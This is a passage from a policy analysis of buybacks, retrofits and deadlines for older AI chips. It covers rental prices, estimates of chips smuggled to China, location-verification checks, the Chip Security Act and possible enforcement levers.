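### The least an owner would accept

The owner of a working chip can keep it and rent it out. A buyback therefore has to offer at least what the owner would earn that way:

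**Minimum price = expected income until retirement − power and hosting + resale value**

The same formula works for a company that uses its own chips, because it would otherwise have to rent some.

Rents vary widely between sources and from week to week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for an H100 on 28 November 2026 and $6.88 for its successor, the H200. In early September, the trading platform Ornn put them at $3.28 and $4.56 (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Advertised rates can also mislead. In mid-October, the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, but an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The A100, which dates from 2020, rented for about $1.35 an hour in December 2025, according to *AI Chip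 Lifespans*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

The table converts some of these rents into minimum prices. It uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so an H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1.4 kilowatts. The other assumptions are invented: the owner rents the chip out 70% of the time, the rent falls by 30% a year, the parts sell for $1,000 at the end, and electricity, space and staff together cost 40 cents per kilowatt-hour.

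| Chip | Rent per hour | Minimum price, one year of use left | Minimum price, three years of use left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 (December 2025) | $6,500 | $10,700 |
| H100 | $2.95 (November 2026) | $14,200 | $25,900 |
| H200 | $4.56 (September 2026) | $24,100 | $47,500 |

The three-year figure for the H100 is close to sellers' asking prices. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, found listings of $25,000 to $35,000 in July. The three-year figure for the H200 looks too high because it is well above the $37,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B200, a newer chip with about two and a half times the computing power. Rents during a shortage are a poor predictor of what a chip will earn three years later.

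The market price also limits what an owner can hold out for. An owner who is offered $35,000 for an H100 can accept, buy another for $30,000 and keep the difference. Listed prices are therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of a small buyback, but a large one would raise those prices.

### How long do old chips stay useful?

In the table, an H100 with three years of use left costs almost twice as much to buy as one with one year left. A chip's remaining life is publicly disputed, because technology companies that spread the cost of chips over too many years overstate their profits. The investor Michael Burry has accused the largest technology companies of doing this.

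CITP argues that chips lose their value well within the five or six years that accountants often allow. Nvidia replies that old chips move to less demanding work, such as running finished models instead of training new ones. CITP doubts that there are enough buyers for this. Nvidia releases a better generation roughly every year, and only companies with power, cooling and expert staff can use the old chips. Most of those are the same companies that are trying to sell. New chips also do more computing per watt, so once a data centre has no spare power, an old chip takes up electricity that a new one could use more profitably. CITP's main evidence was that H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025.

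Since then, rents have mostly risen. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The November 2026 rent of $2.95 is about 40% above CITP's figure, although the two figures come from different sources. CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

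The recent evidence favours a longer life for chips, but the shortage of new ones may explain much of it. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI models' output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If supply catches up, CITP's argument about electricity becomes much stronger. Some signs of this appeared in late 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

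Swings in rental prices matter as much to a buyback as the trend does. The H100 rent on Ornn rose 22% in the month to early September. If a legislature fixes an offer in one year's budget, by the next year that offer could be too low to attract any sellers, or far more than the chips are worth. Car programmes rarely had this problem, because an old car's value changes slowly.

### How many chips did smugglers take to China?

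Chips smuggled into China are an obvious target for a buyback, since those are the chips the US government would most like to remove. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is similar, at 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million.

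Epoch AI estimated the computing power of chips smuggled into China in two ways. For one estimate, it counted chips reported in indictments and the news as diverted from legitimate supply chains, reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the other, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into an overall estimate of 660,000.

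The greatest uncertainty is what share of smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in the diversion cases it lists. But large schemes are presumably easier to notice than small ones, so a few schemes may not account for most smuggled chips overall.

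Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference would pay for about 100,000 H100s at $31,000 each, and it covers only one route.

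### The bill

An H100 cost about $31,000 in mid-2025. At that price, 450,000 chips would cost about $14 billion, nearly five times what the US government spent on Cash for Clunkers. At the prices Spheron found a year later, they would cost $11 billion to $16 billion. The uncertainty about the number of chips matters much more than this change in price. At $31,000 each, Epoch AI's range for that number gives a cost of $6.5 billion to $34 billion.

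Both calculations treat every smuggled chip as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s and most of the rest were A100s. It also estimates that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were the newer B200s and B300s. At the prices in its sales data ($12,000 for an A100, $25,000 for an H100 and around $40,000 for the newer chips), the whole stock would have cost about $13 billion new.

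Buyers in China, however, pay roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. This higher price is the better guide to what a holder there would accept, because it is what a replacement would cost. Using it raises the cost of the buyback to between $19 billion and $26 billion.

A government could instead buy old chips from lawful owners. Epoch AI's sales data imply that Nvidia sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s up to October 2025, and about 900,000 A100s from 2022 onwards. The table compares the scenarios, and its last column shows each group's computing power as a share of the mid-2026 world total of roughly 33 million H100-equivalents.

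| Chips bought | Number | Price of each | Total cost | Share of world computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, at the mid-2025 H100 price | 450,000 | $31,000 | $14 billion | 2% |
| Smuggled chips, at July 2026 H100 listings | 450,000 | $25,000–35,000 | $11–16 billion | 2% |
| Smuggled chips, at resale prices in China | 450,000 | $43,000–58,000 | $19–26 billion | 2% |
| A100s sold since 2022 | 900,000 | $10,700 | $10 billion | 1% |
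| All H100s and H200s | 4.3 million | $25,000–35,000 | $108–151 billion | 13% |

The chips in the bottom row overlap with the smuggled chips, since many of those were H100s. The row's cost estimate is probably too low, because H200s are worth more and a purchase of that size would raise prices.

The smuggled chips, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, make up only 2% of the world total, but they are about a third of China's total and roughly matched everything that the American AI company xAI had at the end of 2025. That is a lot if the aim is to prevent a single hidden project, so a share of the world total isn't always the right measure.

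Destroying the chips would also waste more than destroying the cars did. Cash for Clunkers mostly moved money from taxpayers to owners, and the country lost only cheap old cars. A chip buyback would have to pay roughly what the chips are worth, so nearly all of the money would buy useful equipment that is then destroyed. A government could avoid this waste by running the chips itself in a supervised data centre.

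### The worst chips first

If the government paid the same amount for any AI chip, owners would hand in their least valuable ones, as car owners do under flat scrappage payments. At $20,000 per chip, they would hand in A100s worth about $10,000 and keep their H100s. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's computing power, so the government would pay more than $60,000 to remove as much computing power as one H100 provides.

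Setting a separate price for each model would fix that problem, but chips of the same model also differ in value. An owner with a thousand H100s knows which ones produce errors, overheat or sit in a data centre whose lease is about to end, and would sell those first. The buyback could require each chip to run a demanding job for several hours, the equivalent of checking that a car starts. This would exclude dead chips but not those the owner was about to replace. Records of power use or rental income over the past six months would help show that a chip was still in regular use, as registration and insurance records did for cars.

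Suppose a government pays $25,000 for each H100, plus $500 for administration, and 80% of the chips would otherwise have stayed in use for an average of 18 months (the 80% and the 18 months are invented). Under the cost formula from the car programmes, each chip-year removed costs about $21,000. Renting an H100 around the clock at $2.95 an hour costs about $26,000 a year. A government that needed chips out of use for only a few months could rent them and leave them idle, without paying for any that were about to be retired.

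An offer above the market price would attract chips that nobody had planned to use. If a new H100 costs $25,000 and the government pays $31,000, a dealer can buy one and hand it straight in. Unocal required six months' ownership to stop people doing this with cars. A chip programme could accept only chips that the manufacturer shipped before the government announced the offer, but dealers could still buy up eligible used chips.

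### Would anyone hand in a smuggled chip?

The holders of smuggled chips have the least reason to come forward. Someone outside China who helped divert the chips could be prosecuted, and applying for a payment would supply evidence. The US Department of Justice has indicted several Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. An amnesty would remove the risk of prosecution, but it would also lead future smugglers to think they might be forgiven, and even paid.

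A company inside China has a different reason to refuse. It bought the chips because it couldn't easily get others, and it would be selling them to a government that is trying to limit China's computing power. It is also under no pressure at home to give them up because, according to Epoch AI, selling these chips is legal there. Hong Kong could refuse a licence to a vehicle owner who ignored its offer, but the United States has no such power over a data centre in China.

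Continued smuggling could undo even a successful buyback. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. At that rate, they could replace the entire smuggled stock in less than a year and a half, and their customers could use the buyback payments to buy the replacements.

### Are large owners easier to deal with?

A chip programme looks much more promising with lawful owners. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power presumably know where their chips are and how heavily they use them, so five contracts could cover much of it. The US government would have legal authority over most of the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

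Buying from large owners also lets a government limit adverse selection. It could refuse to buy individual chips and offer a single price for all the H100s in a building, so the owner couldn't sell the bad ones and keep the good ones. The owner could still choose which buildings to offer, but inspectors can compare a few dozen buildings far more easily than a million chips.

The main weakness of this approach is that it buys the chips that cause the least concern. A company with good records can already tell a regulator where its chips are. Poorly documented chips belong mostly to smaller firms, unknown buyers and smugglers, and the five contracts would not cover them.

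Large owners could also demand high prices. If the government has announced that it wants every old chip out of use, each of the five knows that the plan fails without its agreement. Many of the payments could be windfalls, because these companies replace hardware on their own schedules and would offer the chips they already planned to retire that year. If a company has rented out its chips for years ahead, as CoreWeave has, the customer would also need compensation or a replacement.

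### Replacement and growth

If a payment required the seller to buy a new chip, replacing one H100 with one B200 would multiply computing power by about 2.5. If the owners of 450,000 H100s did this, they would add nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole smuggled stock.

Dropping the condition might not help much, because the seller keeps both the money and the electricity supply. The power that runs twelve H100s can run seven B200s, which do nearly 50% more work. The power that runs twelve A100s can run four B200s, which do more than two and a half times as much work as the A100s. To reduce computing, a buyback would have to stop owners from reusing the power or limit how many new chips they could buy.

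Growth in the chip stock poses an even larger problem. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If the computing power of the whole stock grows at that rate, after two years it will be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as large. Chips more than two years old will then hold at most 1 ÷ 6.25, or 16%, of the total, even if none have been retired.

The actual share has been lower because growth was faster. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 1.0 million H100-equivalents by September 2023 and 16.5 million by September 2025. By then, chips over two years old made up about 12% of the units but only 6% of the computing power. Growth has since slowed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6 times in a year, which would put the share at about 11% in mid-2026. It should approach 16% if growth continues at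 2.5 times a year. These estimates leave out sales before 2022 and some manufacturers' sales before 2024, so the true shares could be slightly higher, though retirements would lower them.

Old chips make up an even smaller share of the world's capacity to run AI agents. Li estimates that this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the same year, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. Chips more than a year old therefore had about 38% of the computing power but only 22% of the capacity to run agents.

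The industry added about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If a buyback removed every smuggled chip, sales of new chips at that rate would replace the lost computing power in about 12 days. Replacing every H100 and H200 would take about 11 weeks.

If the aim is traceability, growth in computing power helps the government. If every new chip had to have location verification from today, and computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, chips without verification would fall to 16% of the total within two years, even without a buyback. In the vehicle fleet from the earlier example, where owners replace one in fifteen vehicles each year, 87% would still lack the new equipment after two years. However, the old chips would still exist, and 33 million H100-equivalents would be enough for many very large AI projects. Their smaller share of the total would not make them less useful to someone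 who wants to hide a project.

### Proving that a chip is gone

A government that pays to have chips destroyed has to know that it got the right chip and that nobody can use it again. The truck that Overdrive traced to Mexico had supposedly gone to an approved dismantler, and a chip is much easier to carry across a border than a truck is.

Inspectors could compare printed serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, but this alone would prove little because the numbers can be copied. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a 2024 investigation which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. A seller could do the same to get paid for a chip that is still running elsewhere. Inspectors would need to switch each chip on, read the identity stored in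 its electronics and confirm that it performs like the model on the label. They should also reject any serial number for which someone has already claimed payment.

An inspector who doesn't work for the seller then has to watch the destruction, or the chips have to stay under seal between the test and the shredder. Otherwise the seller could show a working chip and destroy a broken one. This is manageable for 450,000 chips. If each team can test and shred 200 a day, ten teams would finish in about 225 working days.

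The rules also need to specify which parts to destroy. Cash for Clunkers required dealers to destroy the engine and drivetrain but let them sell many other parts. For an AI chip, the essential parts are the processor and the fast memory packaged with it. Cutting through the circuit board isn't enough, because a repairer could move an intact processor to another board. Fans, power supplies and metal cases are harmless, and selling them would recover a little of the cost.

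Broken chips need the same treatment, even though handing them in removes no computing power. A repair shop can combine the working parts of several failed boards into one that runs. A programme that rejected broken chips would save money but leave a supply of spare parts. It could instead pay a small fee close to their scrap value and record them separately, so that nobody counts them as computing power removed.

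## Could older AI chips be retrofitted or retired by a deadline?

In a buyback, the government would pay close to full market price for working AI chips and then destroy them. A retrofit would keep the chips in use and make them easier to find or supervise, much as a soot filter let a Californian owner keep an old truck. No government seems to have ordered owners to retrofit chips already in service. But some of the technology exists, and in early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring it for many exported chips.

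### What can owners add to a chip in service?

The easiest thing to add is software that checks a chip's location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends "ping-based" checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its electronics and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

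**Greatest possible distance in kilometres = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, which is far enough to include Shanghai. A slow reply alone doesn't show that the chip was smuggled, because network congestion also slows replies. But a smuggler can only delay a reply, so tampering with the timing makes a chip look farther away than it is.

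The server locates a chip's key rather than the chip itself. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A machine in Singapore could then use the key to answer the pings while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel suggest identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, which worked with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

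A ping check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The remotely used chips would pass a location check because they are where their owners say they are.

Ping checks are fairly cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's more recent report calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

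Nvidia already offers software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the location check as an option that customers install, so it doesn't require new hardware. The check relies on the chips' "confidential computing" features, which protect data while a chip is processing it. Nvidia introduced these features with the H100, so owners of the older A100 may need a different check. California's oldest heavy trucks were in a similar position, since the state's rule had no step for fitting them with filters.

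Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is at most about 0.5% of the world's AI chips.

On-site audits can confirm that particular chips are in a building, and inspectors don't have to check all of them. If 5% of the chips at a large site are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The inspector has to choose the sample, and the owner shouldn't get much warning.

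CSET's researchers considered other ways to locate chips, including video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips to an inspector. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria.

Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data, so a monitor on the network links between servers could show how many chips are working together and whether their traffic fits the job the owner declared. Technicians would have to install the monitors at every site. Data centres already use ordinary network monitors, but a treaty would need a version that the owner can't bypass and that doesn't expose the owner's data.

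A sealed enclosure would make it harder to extract a key or remove a monitor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a system in which each AI chip has a separate security processor that can prove how the chip has been used and restrict its future use. An enclosure protects the chip and the processor, and the device disables itself if someone tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection one of the less mature parts of the design and doubt that existing seals would be good enough for an agreement between rival states.

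| Addition | What it can verify | Physical access | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | No | Low per chip | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| On-site audit | That particular chips are in the building | Yes, every time | Higher than pings for each diverted chip found | Possible now |
| Network monitor | How many chips work together, and roughly on what | Yes, to install it | No good estimate | Trusted version needs development |
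| Sealed enclosure | That nobody has opened or altered the equipment | Yes, to install it | Perhaps 5–10% of the chip's price | Needs development |

The range for enclosures is only a rough guide. Aarne and Petrie use 5% and 10% as examples of what security might add to the cost of a new chip. For a $31,000 H100, that would be $1,550 to $3,100. Opening up a finished server to add the same protection could cost more.

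### Registration, recall and consolidation

Older chips could undermine an international agreement even if every new chip had security hardware. Aarne and Petrie point out that an owner could lawfully stockpile chips without that hardware, then use them to train a forbidden model. They propose an international registry of chip factories, data centres and relevant chips, including the older ones. Consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt.

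A registry would make a recall possible. Owners could send in the most powerful older chips to have an enclosure fitted, and retire those that weren't worth retrofitting. Much of the cost would come from lost working time. At $2.95 an hour, a week out of service would cost an H100's owner about $500 in lost rent. For all 4.3 million H100s and H200s, a week would cost about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion to buy them.

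The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, proposes moving older chips to sites that inspectors can monitor. Its draft international agreement would apply to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with an optional timetable that sets different dates for different cluster sizes. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies as well as large ones. Once the chips were in monitored buildings, inspectors could control access to them much as the Los Angeles ports controlled trucks at their gates.

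MIRI estimates that a retrofit would take one to two years if governments already tracked the chips, and cites other, longer estimates. Governments are far from that point, because researchers have located only a small share of the chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes simpler checks that governments could put in place sooner, in about a year.

If the world's computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, most of it will be in newer chips by the time a two-year retrofit is finished. Registration and ping checks look like a better first step for most older chips, with the expensive hardware reserved for the largest clusters.

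### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a security mechanism on any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, hardware or physical, and regular on-site audits would also count.

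Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought 1,000 H100s in 2024. If it keeps them in the same data centre, none of the three events occurs, so the requirement probably doesn't apply. If it sells them to another Malaysian company in 2028, the sale is a transfer within a foreign country, so the chips need a security mechanism. Renting them to a Chinese customer over the internet wouldn't trigger the requirement, because no hardware moves. The Act also wouldn't cover chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, unless someone exported them.

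The one-year limit would also let the stock of exempt chips grow. At recent rates, the world's total computing power would more than double in that time, and any new chips that went abroad before the requirement began could stay there without a check.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who used to design chips, replied in November that Nvidia's staff had told him otherwise. He said Nvidia put nothing in writing but that its reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for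 comment.

One supporter's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence is much stronger evidence, because a company is unlikely to make customers use a tool it considers unworkable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the software, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The software's records support audits by the Commerce Department.

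It is still unclear whether the checks work against a determined smuggler. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little unless you know who controls the chip. The second point is more convincing, since a chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first applies less to a check that only has to show that a chip is outside China. CSET's researchers agree that location checks have serious shortcomings, but expect them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs.

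In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

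As of 4 December, however, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so the wording on which older chips are covered could still change. The previous year, Nvidia had lobbied to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill.

### How would a chip deadline compare with the truck rule?

California let owners use only filters that CARB had verified, and some of those still failed. CSET recommends starting with looser rules for chips. Companies could choose their own method while regulators and industry test the options, and the Commerce Department could later require the best one. This avoids committing too early to a poor method, but it could make careful owners pay twice, as truck owners at the Port of Oakland did when they fitted filters and soon had to replace the trucks.

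A truck's filter usually fails because of wear or poor maintenance, but a chip's owner may want to defeat the check, so a one-time certificate would give little assurance. A server can instead ping the chip every day at almost no cost. California didn't begin regular testing of truck filters until 2025, more than a decade after the first filter deadlines.

A chip rule could exempt small clusters, as the truck rule exempted low-mileage trucks, but owners can split up computing power more easily than mileage. Someone with 1,600 H100s could spread them across 107 buildings, with no more than 15 in each. Slow connections between the buildings would make it harder to train one large model, but each group of chips could still run models that had already been trained. A limit on each owner's total would prevent this if the registry showed who owned each chip.

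CARB's delays rewarded truck owners who had put off buying a $15,000 filter. Chip owners would have less reason to put off installing free software. They would have as much reason as the truck owners to delay buying an enclosure that costs thousands of dollars and a week's rental income, and perhaps more, since a two-year delay could cover most of an old chip's remaining life.

The Chip Security Act's deadlines have already become longer since the bill was introduced in May 2025, according to Rehman. The March 2026 text also requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives the Commerce Department a reason to accept less if companies say they aren't ready.

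### What could take the place of registration?

California's deadlines worked much better once the state could refuse to renew a truck's registration. Chips don't need registration to operate, so a government would have to find something else owners need that it could withhold if they missed the deadline.

CSET researchers propose that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and report chips that are somewhere else. A chip that stopped responding to pings would then stand out, much as a truck missing from CARB's database did. This is only part of what California had, because enforcement also requires something the government can withhold from offenders.

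The most direct penalty would be to stop the chip from working. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster once planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of the same name, quotes a clause saying that the Act doesn't require mechanisms such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside permitted areas. The Act would therefore help the government find diverted chips without giving it the equivalent of a block on a vehicle's registration.

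Nvidia could refuse to provide updated drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chip, for chips that haven't passed a check. The penalty would be mild at first, because the old driver would keep working, but the chip would gradually miss security fixes and support for new programs. Owners with good engineers could manage without updates for a long time, and someone might copy an update from a compliant machine.

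Resale is a more natural time to check chips. The Chip Security Act would apply to transfers within foreign countries, and CNAS has proposed that companies notify the Commerce Department whenever they re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. California's motor vehicle department similarly refuses to transfer a truck that doesn't comply. But a cloud company could avoid a check at resale, because it can earn money from a chip for the chip's whole life without selling it.

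Rules on hosting and renting can apply to chips that never change owners. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply Chinese companies with computing power above 12 million points on the department's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

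This rule is probably the closest thing yet to a deadline for chips that are already installed. It regulates a service, so it applies regardless of when a chip was shipped. California's truck owners had years to comply, but this rule gives data centres only 90 days from the date it took effect, and nobody knows yet whether that deadline will hold.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts, including cooling, so grid operators could help enforce registration at the largest sites by asking for proof of it before connecting a site or increasing its supply. This check would miss small clusters, because sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars.

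The strongest pressure on lawful owners may come from their need for new chips. Nvidia now asks cloud companies for lists of their customers before it allocates chips, according to the same article by Faisal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners. Nvidia could also supply new chips only to companies that have retrofitted their old ones. This would work best during a shortage, and it wouldn't affect owners who buy from smugglers or don't want more chips.

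None of these checkpoints would affect a chip that someone has already smuggled into China and is running without Nvidia's help. A deadline would therefore work mainly on owners who want to stay in the legal market.

### Objections from owners and foreign governments

Nvidia says its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety replies that the Chip Security Act requires none of these. That answers the fear that the law would force Nvidia to let the US government switch off a customer's chips, but any added software can still have flaws. A central database of the world's AI chip locations would also be a valuable target for hackers and foreign spies.

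How much privacy customers lose depends on the method. A ping reveals roughly where a chip is, while network monitors could expose what a company is working on. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence combines communication delays with data from the servers themselves, so customers have to trust Nvidia with more than their chips' location. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the ping system, partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

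Foreign buyers may also dislike equipment that reports to another country's government. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace in *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. For example, a country that refuses tracked chips could buy Chinese ones, though few buyers can be that selective during a shortage.

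China objected to the whole package of chip bills when senators moved in July to add them to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An international agreement would need China's consent to registration and inspections on its territory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that neither has to trust seals made by the side it is inspecting.
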